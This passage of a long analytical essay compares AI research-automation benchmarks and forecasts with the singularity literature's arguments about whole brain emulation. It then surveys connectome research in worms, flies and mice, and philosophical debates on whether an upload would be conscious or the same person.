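Naam makes the most direct comparison between benchmarks and real research. Using figures from OpenAI and Google, he estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on internal tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. The OpenAI figure is already adjusted upward for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations from the Epoch index to METR's scale give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long.

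Part of that gap was to be expected, because a specialist who knows the project may need only a tenth of the time that METR's newcomers take. The same task therefore counts as shorter inside a company. The remaining factor of three or four presumably arises because the company's work is messier.

Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. This seems right, but much depends on the choice of 80%. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's published success rates, and placing each group of tasks at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, gives:

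| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The curve became flatter (*b* fell from 1.0 to 0.66), so agents improved a great deal on long tasks but still failed surprisingly often on short ones. The exact values are very uncertain because each curve has only two points and the mix of tasks changed. Still, someone who can check the work and discard failures would see a lot of progress in these data, while someone who needs reliable agents would see little. In AI research, checking is probably easier for tasks like making a program faster than for choosing what to study.

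### Forecasts

The most aggressive forecasts extrapolate from the AI companies' own measurements. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's index and projected that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A September 2026 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others says that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to the magazine Exame.

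The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is far more cautious. In spring 2026, its median expert predicted artificial general intelligence in 2050 and its median superforecaster (a forecaster with an excellent record) predicted 2047, assuming it arrives this century. The panel and the less cautious forecasters are partly forecasting different things. The institute's definition requires AI to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas a feedback loop only requires AI that can do AI research.

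Recent forecasts have been both too low and too high. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was 40 hours. GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours by September. Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. But the AI 2027 scenario, published in 2025, had AI by now completing tasks that take people months, and METR's latest figure is a week.

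If METR's horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, then by about April 2027 AI will succeed half the time at tasks that take people a working month. Whitfill and colleagues had projected 2029 from an older, slower trend, even without a slowdown in computing. Extrapolating from the 50% horizon for OpenAI's internal tasks in the table above gives mid-2029.

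## The place of mind uploading in singularity writing

The AI systems in these measurements learned their skills from text and practice tasks, and none is a copy of a human brain. Some singularity writers used to think the first human-level machine might be such a copy. Others expected superhuman machines to come first and make uploading possible, or recommended uploading as a way for people to keep up with those machines. These claims need separate evidence, but the same author often makes more than one.

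### A route, a result and a way to keep up

In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) lists whole brain emulation as one of five routes to superintelligence. Engineers would preserve a brain, slice and image it, and run a computer model based on the images, "literally making a digital copy of a particular human mind". He thinks this needs very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. The other four routes are AI that borrows a few principles from the brain, AI worked out from mathematics, brute computing force, and better human brains.

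In his best-known promise, Kurzweil presents the end of death as a result of the singularity. He says, in a passage that Thorstad quotes, that nanotechnology will then "ultimately turn even death into a soluble problem". The young Yudkowsky had similar hopes. Announcing his essay *Staring Into The Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1996) gave humanity an interim purpose: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He later wrote in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that he had got large chunks of the essay wrong.

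Yudkowsky and Kurzweil also both described uploading as a route to the singularity. In *Re: Interesting Pieces of the Future*, a 1999 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky accepted an estimate that uploading one person would take an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project and arrive around 2040 at the rate of progress at the time. He wrote that the first upload would provide "a Singularity on a silver platter", because engineers could speed that person up. Wired's *Reverse engineering of human brain* (2010) reports that Kurzweil expected simulating the brain to be a first step towards more powerful machines. His article *Live forever, uploading the human brain, closer than you think* (around 2000) predicted that billions of scanners the size of blood cells would record every neural feature of a living brain within thirty years, well before 2045, his date for the singularity.

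Chalmers is more interested in uploading as a way for people to keep up with machines. He sees four possible futures for people once machines surpass human intelligence: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He prefers integration, in which "we become superintelligent systems ourselves". Improving living brains might be enough at first, but biological tissue is slow, so he thinks people would eventually have to give it up, either all at once or by replacing parts of the brain gradually. Uploading alone doesn't raise intelligence, so an uploaded person would also have to keep improving as fast as the machines did.

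### The emulation argument for human-level AI

In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers gives emulation the main role in his case that human-level AI will arrive. The argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine.
3. An emulation of it would be a human-level AI.

The first premise relies on biology, since every other organ appears to be a system of parts that obey physical laws. The physicist Roger Penrose denies that any ordinary computer could do what the brain does. Chalmers points out that Penrose still considers the brain a physical mechanism, and that engineers might therefore build an artificial one that uses the same processes.

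Philosophers such as John Searle dispute the third premise, arguing that an emulation might behave intelligently without having a mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone. This seems fair here, because a machine that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

The second premise is the weakest. Chalmers argues that computers can simulate physical processes as closely as we like. Even if that is true in principle, the brain contains about 10<sup>26</sup> atoms, and nobody could build a computer large enough to simulate them all. Whether emulation is practical depends on how much of that detail it can leave out.

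In his reply, Chalmers expects good simulations of individual cells and their connections by the end of this century. He adds a century for the remaining structure of the brain and another for the body and its surroundings, reaching about 2300. He calls these seat-of-the-pants estimates. They support his cautious conclusion that human-level AI will arrive within centuries, but not Kurzweil's dates.

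Mind uploading is attractive because people can copy something they don't understand. Igor Aleksander objected that designing a machine more intelligent than humans would require complete knowledge of our own minds. Chalmers answered that brute-force emulation could come first and understanding later, once researchers had an emulation to experiment on.

### What depends on what

An intelligence explosion through software requires AI that is good at AI research, whether or not that AI resembles a brain. Brain emulation could arrive after a century or two of ordinary neuroscience, even if technology never accelerated.

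| Role of uploading | If nobody can emulate a brain | If no explosion happens |
|---|---|---|
| Route to human-level AI | An explosion has to start from another kind of AI | Emulation can still arrive |
| Result of superintelligence | An explosion can still happen, but without uploads | People have to develop uploading themselves |
| Way to keep up | People need another method or fall behind | People have much less to keep up with |

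Doubts about emulation weaken an author's case for an intelligence explosion only to the extent that the case relies on emulation. Suppose the chance of emulating a brain this century is 50%, the chance of human-level AI by other means is 80%, and the two are independent. The chance of getting human-level AI by either route is then 90%, and a proof that emulation is impossible would lower it to 80%. If the chance by other means were 99%, the same proof would lower the total by only half a percentage point.

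Brain emulation and other kinds of AI both become easier as computing gets cheaper, so someone who expects chips to stop improving soon has a reason to doubt both. But objections specific to emulation, such as the difficulty of scanning a brain, don't apply to other kinds of AI.

### Hanson's emulation economy

Robin Hanson has worked out in most detail how emulation could transform the world without superintelligence. He began with a 1994 article, *If Uploads Come First*, and expanded the idea into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), "em" being short for emulation. His argument starts from the cost of an extra worker. Once one emulated engineer exists, a company can copy her, with her education, for the price of the hardware. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* likewise puts the cost of another copy at close to zero, apart from hardware.

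The supply of labour can then grow as fast as factories can build computers. Let *c* be the cost of one emulated worker's computer and other equipment, *w* the yearly output that this worker adds after upkeep, and *s* the share of that output that owners reinvest in more workers. The workforce grows at the rate

$$g = \frac{s\,w}{c}$$

If *c* is $200,000, *w* is $100,000 and owners reinvest half, the workforce grows by 25% a year and doubles about every three years. The human population grows by less than 1% a year. Because *c* includes equipment as well as computers, the stock of equipment grows with the workforce, and output can grow at about the same rate.

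So far, growth has jumped to a higher rate but isn't accelerating. It accelerates if the emulated workers also do research that makes computers cheaper or labour more productive. Halving *c* doubles the growth rate. This doesn't require a mind more intelligent than the person whose brain the company copied. As in the models of machine labour, growth accelerates because output again depends on the number of inventors, and the number of inventors on output.

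Emulations could also run faster than people. Hanson expects a typical emulation to think roughly a thousand times as fast as a person, fitting a year of thought into less than nine hours. He expects wages to fall to about the cost of running an emulation, because an employer can always make another copy of someone who will work for less. He also guesses that the economy would double every month or so.

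#### Objections

A monthly doubling is a very strong claim because, by the formula, each worker and its equipment would have to earn back their cost in about six weeks, even if owners reinvested everything. Software can be copied instantly, but chip factories and power stations take time to build, and faster thinking shortens only part of that work. Growth could still be much faster than today's even if it fell far short of Hanson's figure.

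Emulations might also be too expensive to matter at first. At 2023 prices, an emulation that ran on a single H100 would cost about $6,600 a year, counting electricity and the price of the chip spread over five years. If it needed a thousand H100s, it would cost $6.6 million a year, and employers would use it only to replace some of the best-paid people in the world. With performance per dollar doubling every two and a half years, that cost would take about 17 years to fall to $66,000 a year.

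The speed of the change therefore depends on whether scanning, hardware or modelling is ready last. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 study guide to Bostrom's book, notes his point that the order also affects how much warning people get. If computing power comes last, the first emulations will be slow and expensive, and the economy will change gradually. If a working model of the neuron comes last, computers will already be cheap, and employers could make millions of copies soon after the first successful emulation.

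Emulations would also have the wishes of the people they were copied from, and perhaps a claim to the same rights. Some would refuse the work, and governments could limit copying. Hanson argues that a few hundred willing people would be enough, since employers could copy them billions of times. This doesn't solve the problem of legal limits, but a ban would need wide international support, because any country that allowed copying could outgrow the others.

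The most important objection is that better machines might replace emulations almost immediately, or arrive before them. Bostrom expects research on emulation to "spill over into neuromorphic AI", meaning AI that uses some of the brain's methods without copying any particular brain, before anyone produces even a distorted human mind. Even if emulation came first, it would probably not be the final stage. *Superintelligence 27*, a later part of the study guide, describes Bostrom's worry that the world would still face a second transition, from emulations to AI. Hanson partly accepts this. He thinks the age of emulations might last only a year or two of calendar time, although a typical emulation would experience it as a thousand years or more.

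### Improving the first emulation

Bostrom suggests that recalcitrance would fall after the first emulation because the remaining work would be mostly software. The first emulation requires enormous progress in scanning and image processing, but after that programmers could simplify the model and add emulations of people with other talents.

Thorstad replies that such early gains tend not to last. Bostrom has only a partial defence against this, because he also expects the easy improvements to emulations to run out after a while.

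A burst of easy improvements could be large, though Thorstad is right that it wouldn't be an explosion. Suppose simpler models let each emulation run on a hundredth of the computing power. The same computers could then run a hundred times as many researchers, all as intelligent as before. If emulations did all the research, Davidson and Houlden's central values imply that software progress would become about four times as fast. This gain would happen only once. Whether progress then accelerated would depend on the returns to research, as it does for any other kind of AI, and emulation doesn't raise those returns.

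### How language models changed the expected order

AI researchers as a whole never expected emulation to be the main route to human-level AI. According to the 2014 study guide, a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. No respondent from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors chose whole brain emulation, but 46% of those at conferences on artificial general intelligence did. The idea appealed mostly to people who already thought a lot about human-level AI, including many singularity writers.

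Language models have since made it much more likely that other kinds of AI will come before brain emulation. They learned many human skills from what people had written, without anyone having to scan a brain. In November 2026, METR estimated GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week, whereas no emulation of a human brain exists. That estimate is far better evidence of progress than any there is for emulation, though it doesn't settle when AI will match people at everything.

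This makes Chalmers's emulation argument less important than it was in 2012. It was meant to show that human-level AI is possible even if every other approach fails, and one of the other approaches is now doing well. Hanson's economic analysis remains more relevant, because a company can also copy an AI agent for the price of the hardware. Emulation now looks more plausible as a result of advanced AI than as a route to it, with AI doing much of the neuroscience. The AI wouldn't need to be superintelligent to help, since even a system that was only good at tracing nerve cells in images would shorten the work.

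### Whether to pay for preservation now

The order and timing matter to anyone who hopes to be uploaded after death. Companies already offer to preserve people's brains or bodies, and Thorstad argues that the case for paying depends on how soon one expects a singularity. Preservation is expensive, and a longer wait makes it more likely that the method will fail, that a better one will replace it, or that the company will go out of business. People who think preservation works better on a living body risk more, because the procedure would kill them.

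If the chance of losing a preserved brain is 1% a year, a brain preserved in 2026 has an 83% chance of lasting until 2045, Kurzweil's date, but only a 6% chance of lasting until 2300, when Chalmers's three centuries of work would be complete. Both figures are upper limits because they assume that the procedure preserves whatever an emulation would need.

Expecting uploading soon strengthens only some people's reasons to pay for preservation. A healthy thirty-year-old who expects uploading by 2045 will probably live to see it and may not need preservation, whereas an eighty-year-old with the same expectation has much more to gain. In both cases, the date of uploading matters, whether or not there is an intelligence explosion. Someone who doubts that AI will ever improve itself explosively, but expects neuroscientists to emulate a human brain by 2080, could still reasonably pay.

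## What mind uploading would itself require

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), written after a workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes what uploading would require once a brain had been preserved. Engineers would scan the brain, turn the scan into a software model, and run the model with a simulated body in simulated surroundings.

Mind uploading would have to produce an emulation, which reproduces the processes inside the brain, not just a simulation, which reproduces the brain's outputs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or report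 that it was missing.

### From a brain to a running model

Nobody can scan a living brain in enough detail for uploading, so the available method destroys it. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. The workshop's consensus was that each image point should cover 5 by 5 nanometres on slices 50 nanometres thick, because the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres wide. At a resolution of 10 nanometres in every direction, images of a human brain would fill more than two zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte drives.

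Software then has to follow every fibre from slice to slice, find the synapses (the contacts through which neurons signal to each other) and work out how each cell and synapse behaves. Tracing is laborious because people have to correct the software's mistakes. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) puts this work at 33 person-years for the first complete map of an adult fly's brain. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take about 20 million person-years. Newer software makes far fewer errors, so tracing may not remain the main obstacle. Working out how the cells behave is harder, because electron microscope images show their shapes but very little of their chemistry.

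The finished model needs enough computing power and memory, and something to control. The roadmap assumes that simulating the brain and a few parts of the body will be enough.

### How much detail is enough

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels of detail at which a brain could be simulated. At the two coarsest, the units are whole brain regions, and the finest includes quantum effects. For the levels in between, the table gives their estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a human brain in real time. The last column converts these estimates into a number of H100 chips, at about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second each.

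| Level | What the model tracks | Calculations per second | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | average activity of groups of neurons | 10<sup>15</sup> | 1 |
| 4 | each neuron's firing and each synapse's state | 10<sup>18</sup> | 1,000 |
| 5 | also voltages, currents and ion channels within cells | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10 million |
| 6 | also concentrations of signalling and other small molecules | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10 billion |
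| 7 | also proteins and gene activity | 10<sup>26</sup> | 100 billion |
| 8 | also the states of protein complexes | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>12</sup> |
| 9 | also where the complexes are in the cell | 10<sup>30</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 10 | single molecules | 10<sup>43</sup> | 10<sup>28</sup> |

In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two hoped that a less detailed level would do, and two suspected that parts of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first. Even between levels 4 and 6, the computing required varies by a factor of ten million. That is 23 doublings, or almost sixty years if computing per dollar doubles every two and a half years. A level 6 emulation on H100s would use about twice the electricity the world now generates. With chips at the estimated efficiency limit for conventional designs, it would need about 34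 gigawatts, which is conceivable for one emulation but too much for each member of a workforce.

The level of detail that whole brain emulation requires is unknown because it depends on whether the brain has scale separation, meaning there is a level below which details need not be modelled. Engineers can predict what a computer will do from its bits, without following each electron, because the small-scale events affect the result only through the bits. Turbulent water has no such level, so a coarse model of it goes wrong. If the brain has no such level, or has one too detailed to simulate, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

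Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, so small events sometimes matter. But brains work despite being noisy, and an emulation whose errors were smaller than that noise might be practically indistinguishable from the original. Researchers can only find out how much biological detail an emulation needs by modelling small nervous systems at several levels and comparing the results with real animals. Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues still listed this as a central unresolved question.

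### What the wiring maps have shown so far

Nobody has yet built a model that reproduces everything the roundworm *C. elegans* does, even though it has only 302 neurons (or 300 by some newer counts). Biologists published a map of the neurons' connections, a connectome, in 1986, after spending 15 years piecing it together from several worms. OpenWorm, a community project started in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that crawls but still can't follow a chemical trail or learn. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, zigzags towards a chemical as real worms do, but it includes only 136 of the neurons, and its builders adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms.

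One reason is that the worm's signals don't travel only along its wiring. In an experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers activated neurons with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs. The results often differed from predictions based on the map, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells the neurons don't touch. No existing worm simulation includes neuropeptides, a large class of these chemicals.

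Data on the worm's brain activity are also scarce. One group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. If their scaling trend holds, predicting about two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Between two worms of the same age and sex, 40% to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ, so a model built from several worms doesn't emulate any one of them.

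#### The fruit fly

The first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, published in 2024, covers 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses in a female. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a running model that year, adding little to the map itself. According to Mineault, they gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its synapse count by one constant, which they chose by trial and error. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neuron that makes a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. The model also predicted which cells would take part along the way. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) reports that some of these predictions held up in living flies and others didn't.

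That is an impressive result for such a simple model, and it shows that wiring alone can explain part of a reflex. But the map leaves out how strong and fast each synapse is, how each cell responds to current, how connections change with learning, and how substances such as octopamine alter the behaviour of a whole circuit.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated body and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The virtual fly walks, cleans its head, turns towards smells and feeds. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the published brain model came from Shiu's paper, and that Eon hadn't released the new code linking brain and body. Without it, outsiders can't tell how much of the behaviour comes from the fly's wiring and how much from the engineers. A simple test would be to shuffle the connections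 at random. If the virtual fly still walked equally well, the original wiring would be contributing nothing to the walking.

Maps that include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, should make such links less arbitrary. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published in September, presents one with 166,691 neurons. *Complete Fruit Fly Connectome Mapped* (Scientific Frontline, 2026) reports that another team had already mapped a brain and nerve cord together and found that local circuits in the body parts involved control many of the fly's behaviours. An emulation of the brain alone would therefore lack some of the circuits that control how a fly behaves.

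The September map also inspired a wave of videos in which virtual flies played computer games. Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find, and most didn't run a complete loop from sensation to movement. A fly that seemed to play the rhythm game Beat Saber had been overtrained on a single track and made little use of what it saw. Mineault concludes that "we have not uploaded flies". *The cyborg fly* (2026), a November preprint, describes a similar limit in its subtitle: "reflexes survive engineered actuators, coordination needs stand-ins".

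#### Mice and people

The largest densely mapped piece of a mouse's brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, which the MICrONS project published in 2025. It contains about 120,000 neurons, and software detected 523 million synapses, but people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. Before slicing the tissue, the team recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos. The data are unusually valuable because a modeller needs wiring and activity from the same animal to learn how the wiring produces the activity. A human sample of similar size contains about 16,000 neurons, of which people have fully checked 104.

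| | Neurons | Human brain (86 billion neurons) is larger by | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | 285 million times | about ten complete maps, models of some behaviours |
| Female fly, brain | 139,255 | 620,000 times | complete map, models of some reflexes |
| Male fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,691 | 520,000 times | complete map |
| Mouse, cubic millimetre of cortex | 120,000 | 720,000 times | map, mostly unchecked, with recordings |
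| Mouse, whole brain | 70 million | 1,200 times | no complete map |
| Human, cubic millimetre of cortex | 16,000 | 5 million times | map, almost entirely unchecked |

Recording what neurons do is further behind than mapping them. No one has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once with single-cell precision, even in the worm. In mice the record is about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain, and the method is too slow to catch many individual signals. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult, so they want researchers to learn in worms, fish and flies how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, then apply those rules to larger brains. Expansion microscopy is a promising tool for this because it swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve synapses, while keeping chemical labels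 that electron microscopy can't provide. No one knows whether rules learned in a fly would apply to a person.

### Why faster computers are not enough

Running the model is the only one of the roadmap's three capabilities that improves steadily as chips get cheaper. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that computers advance whether or not anyone wants to emulate a brain. Progress in handling large amounts of tissue, scanning it quickly and inferring function from images depends on a few researchers with modest budgets. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

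Computing power is a minor obstacle to brain emulation at present. With simple models of neurons, emulating a mouse brain would take about 10<sup>14</sup> calculations a second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single recent AI chip is fast enough, and four to seven of them would have enough memory. Yet nobody has emulated a mouse, because nobody has mapped its brain's wiring, let alone measured the strengths of its synapses. Eon plans to emulate one within two years, which would require a map about 500 times as large as the MICrONS cubic millimetre. The worm is an even clearer example, since its nervous system runs on an ordinary home computer.

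Better computers do help with tracing, most of which is now done by AI. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The cost per neuron has halved roughly every five years since 1986, and at that pace a human brain would cost a billion dollars in about seventy years. Progress has been faster lately, so this estimate may be too pessimistic, but human neurons are much larger than those of a fish larva and cost more to trace.

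A thousandfold improvement in chips would make an emulation much cheaper to run, but it would not supply the measurements of synapse strength needed to build one. Computing could therefore improve as Kurzweil projects until 2045, and there could still be no emulation to run.

### Whether an upload would be conscious

An accurate emulation would say it was conscious, because the original would have. This isn't good evidence of consciousness, since the emulation would say the same thing whether or not it had any experiences.

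Some philosophers, including John Searle and Ned Block, are sympathetic to the view that consciousness depends on biology. Searle compared a simulated mind to a simulated rainstorm, which doesn't get anyone wet. Functionalists such as Daniel Dennett think that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever they are made of. Chalmers agrees with them on this point. He concedes that nobody knows how a computer could be conscious, but points out that nobody knows how a lump of neurons could be either, and he sees no difference in principle that makes neurons the better candidate.

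His main argument uses a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a patient's neurons one at a time until the whole brain is electronic. Each replacement responds to every input exactly as the old neuron did, so the patient behaves normally throughout. If the final brain isn't conscious, consciousness either vanished suddenly or faded gradually.

If the patient's consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or even a small part of one, made the difference between full experience and none. If it faded, at some point the patient saw only shades of grey while sincerely praising a red sunset and reasoning well about everything else. Chalmers finds both possibilities very hard to believe and concludes that the patient stays conscious. Consciousness, unlike wetness, would then depend only on how a system is organised, so a good enough emulation would be conscious.

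One reason to doubt Chalmers's argument is that people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients with brain damage are blind but insist that they can see. But those patients walk into furniture, whereas Chalmers's patient never makes a mistake that would reveal the loss. A more serious objection is that the replacements are designed to keep the patient's words the same. The patient would praise the sunset whether or not they still experienced its red, so their failure to complain isn't evidence that the experience remains. Chalmers has to rely on the claim that a rational mind can't be so out of touch with its own experience, which a committed biological theorist can deny.

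Integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, raises another problem because it ties consciousness to the physical connections inside a machine. Under the theory, chips wired together like neurons might be conscious, while an ordinary computer running a perfect emulation of a brain would have almost no experience. Chalmers allows the replacements to be software on a distant computer linked to the brain by radio, but a supporter of the theory would say that this would make the patient's experience fade.

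Chalmers also predicts that most people will stop doubting once their friends have partly electronic brains and behave normally. He is probably right that they would, but they would be relying on behaviour that both sides of the debate expect. I think the argument makes conscious uploads more likely than not, provided the emulation is close to perfect. It gives much less reason to think that a rough model is conscious if it merely passes for the original in conversation.

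### Whether it would be the same person

Even a conscious upload might be a different person from the original. A molecule-for-molecule copy of you would have the same thoughts as you, but you would still die if someone killed you and spared the copy.

Chalmers gives an argument for the pessimistic view that destructive uploading is death. Suppose a laboratory uploads Dave without harming his brain. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. It is natural to say that BioDave, not DigiDave, is Dave. But DigiDave would be exactly the same if the laboratory had destroyed the brain. If he isn't Dave when the brain survives, it is hard to see how destroying it could make him Dave.

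One reply is that a person survives as their closest continuation. On this view, DigiDave is Dave only if BioDave is gone. Many people dislike this answer because it makes DigiDave's identity depend on what happens to somebody else's body.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) suggests a better one. Imagine that surgeons put the two halves of a brain into two bodies, and both people wake up with the original's memories and character. They can't both be identical to the original, because they are different people. Yet it would be odd to call the operation a death, since either half alone would have counted as survival. Parfit concludes that what matters is a special relation between earlier and later selves, largely psychological continuity, rather than identity. A person can have that relation to two successors, so on this view Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave. Chalmers counts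 it as an uncomfortable consequence that the two would still have to settle who gets the house.

The argument for the optimistic view again involves replacing the brain bit by bit. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with electronics every month, so that after 100 months nothing biological is left. If no single month's replacement kills him, he is alive at the end. A critic who says that one month's replacement did kill him can be asked about smaller and smaller steps, until the critic has to say that losing one neuron is fatal, yet people lose neurons all the time. Then suppose the surgeons finish in hours, minutes or seconds. If Dave survives all of these, Chalmers asks why he wouldn't also survive an instant replacement.

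The pessimist's best answer is that the stages in between matter, just as a ship remains the same ship if its crew replaces the planks one by one, but a copy built from scratch is a new ship. Chalmers thinks this reply has some force, though whether a ship is the same may be only a question of words, and survival seems to be more than that. He leans towards optimism but would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading. He is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading.

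Gradual uploading is also the method furthest from existing technology. It would need a device that could learn to imitate each living neuron and then replace it, whereas every wiring map so far comes from slices of dead tissue. People who pay for brain preservation in the hope of uploading would most likely get the destructive kind.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive uploading. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38% thought that a person would survive a teletransporter that destroys the body and builds a copy from new matter, and 31% thought that the person would die. The 2020 survey asked about uploading itself, and a little over half thought that the person would die, while a little over a quarter thought that the person would survive.

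Chalmers also considers people who leave no brain behind. A superintelligent machine might reconstruct them from videos, writings, medical scans and other people's memories. The diary example suggests a limit to this, because records contain far less information than the brain that produced them. Even a superintelligent machine would have to invent whatever the records didn't determine, and a convincing invention is unlikely to count as survival, even in Parfit's sense.

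### What an explosion needs from all this

The roadmap treats these requirements as separate measures of success. An emulation might behave like a typical human brain, behave like one particular brain, do a person's job, have experiences, or continue the original person's life. Sandberg and Bostrom think the first three can be achieved without strong philosophical assumptions.

An emulated researcher only has to be able to do its job. Emulating a typical human brain wouldn't quite be enough, because it would lack an education, so an employer would want an emulation with a particular scientist's skills. The emulation could lose the scientist's childhood memories without much harm to the research. Consciousness wouldn't affect the quality of its chip designs, though it would matter enormously for how people should treat it.

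| Requirement | For an emulated researcher | For survival by uploading |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks and learns like a human brain | yes | yes |
| Keeps the original's skills | yes | yes |
| Keeps personal memories and character | no | yes |
| Is conscious | no | yes |
| Is the same person, or preserves what matters in survival | no | yes |
| Runs fast and cheaply | yes | no |

Suppose someone puts the chance of accurate emulation this century at 50%, the chance that such an emulation would be conscious at 80%, and the chance that a conscious one would count as survival at 60%. The chance of surviving by uploading is then 24%. Of the three estimates, only the first matters for an intelligence explosion, which also depends on the cost of running the emulation. Speed is the only requirement that is stricter for an emulation used for research than for an upload meant for survival. Like the people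 in Hutter's simulated society, an upload wouldn't notice running at a hundredth of normal speed if its world slowed down too, but an emulated researcher at that speed would take a century to do a year's work.
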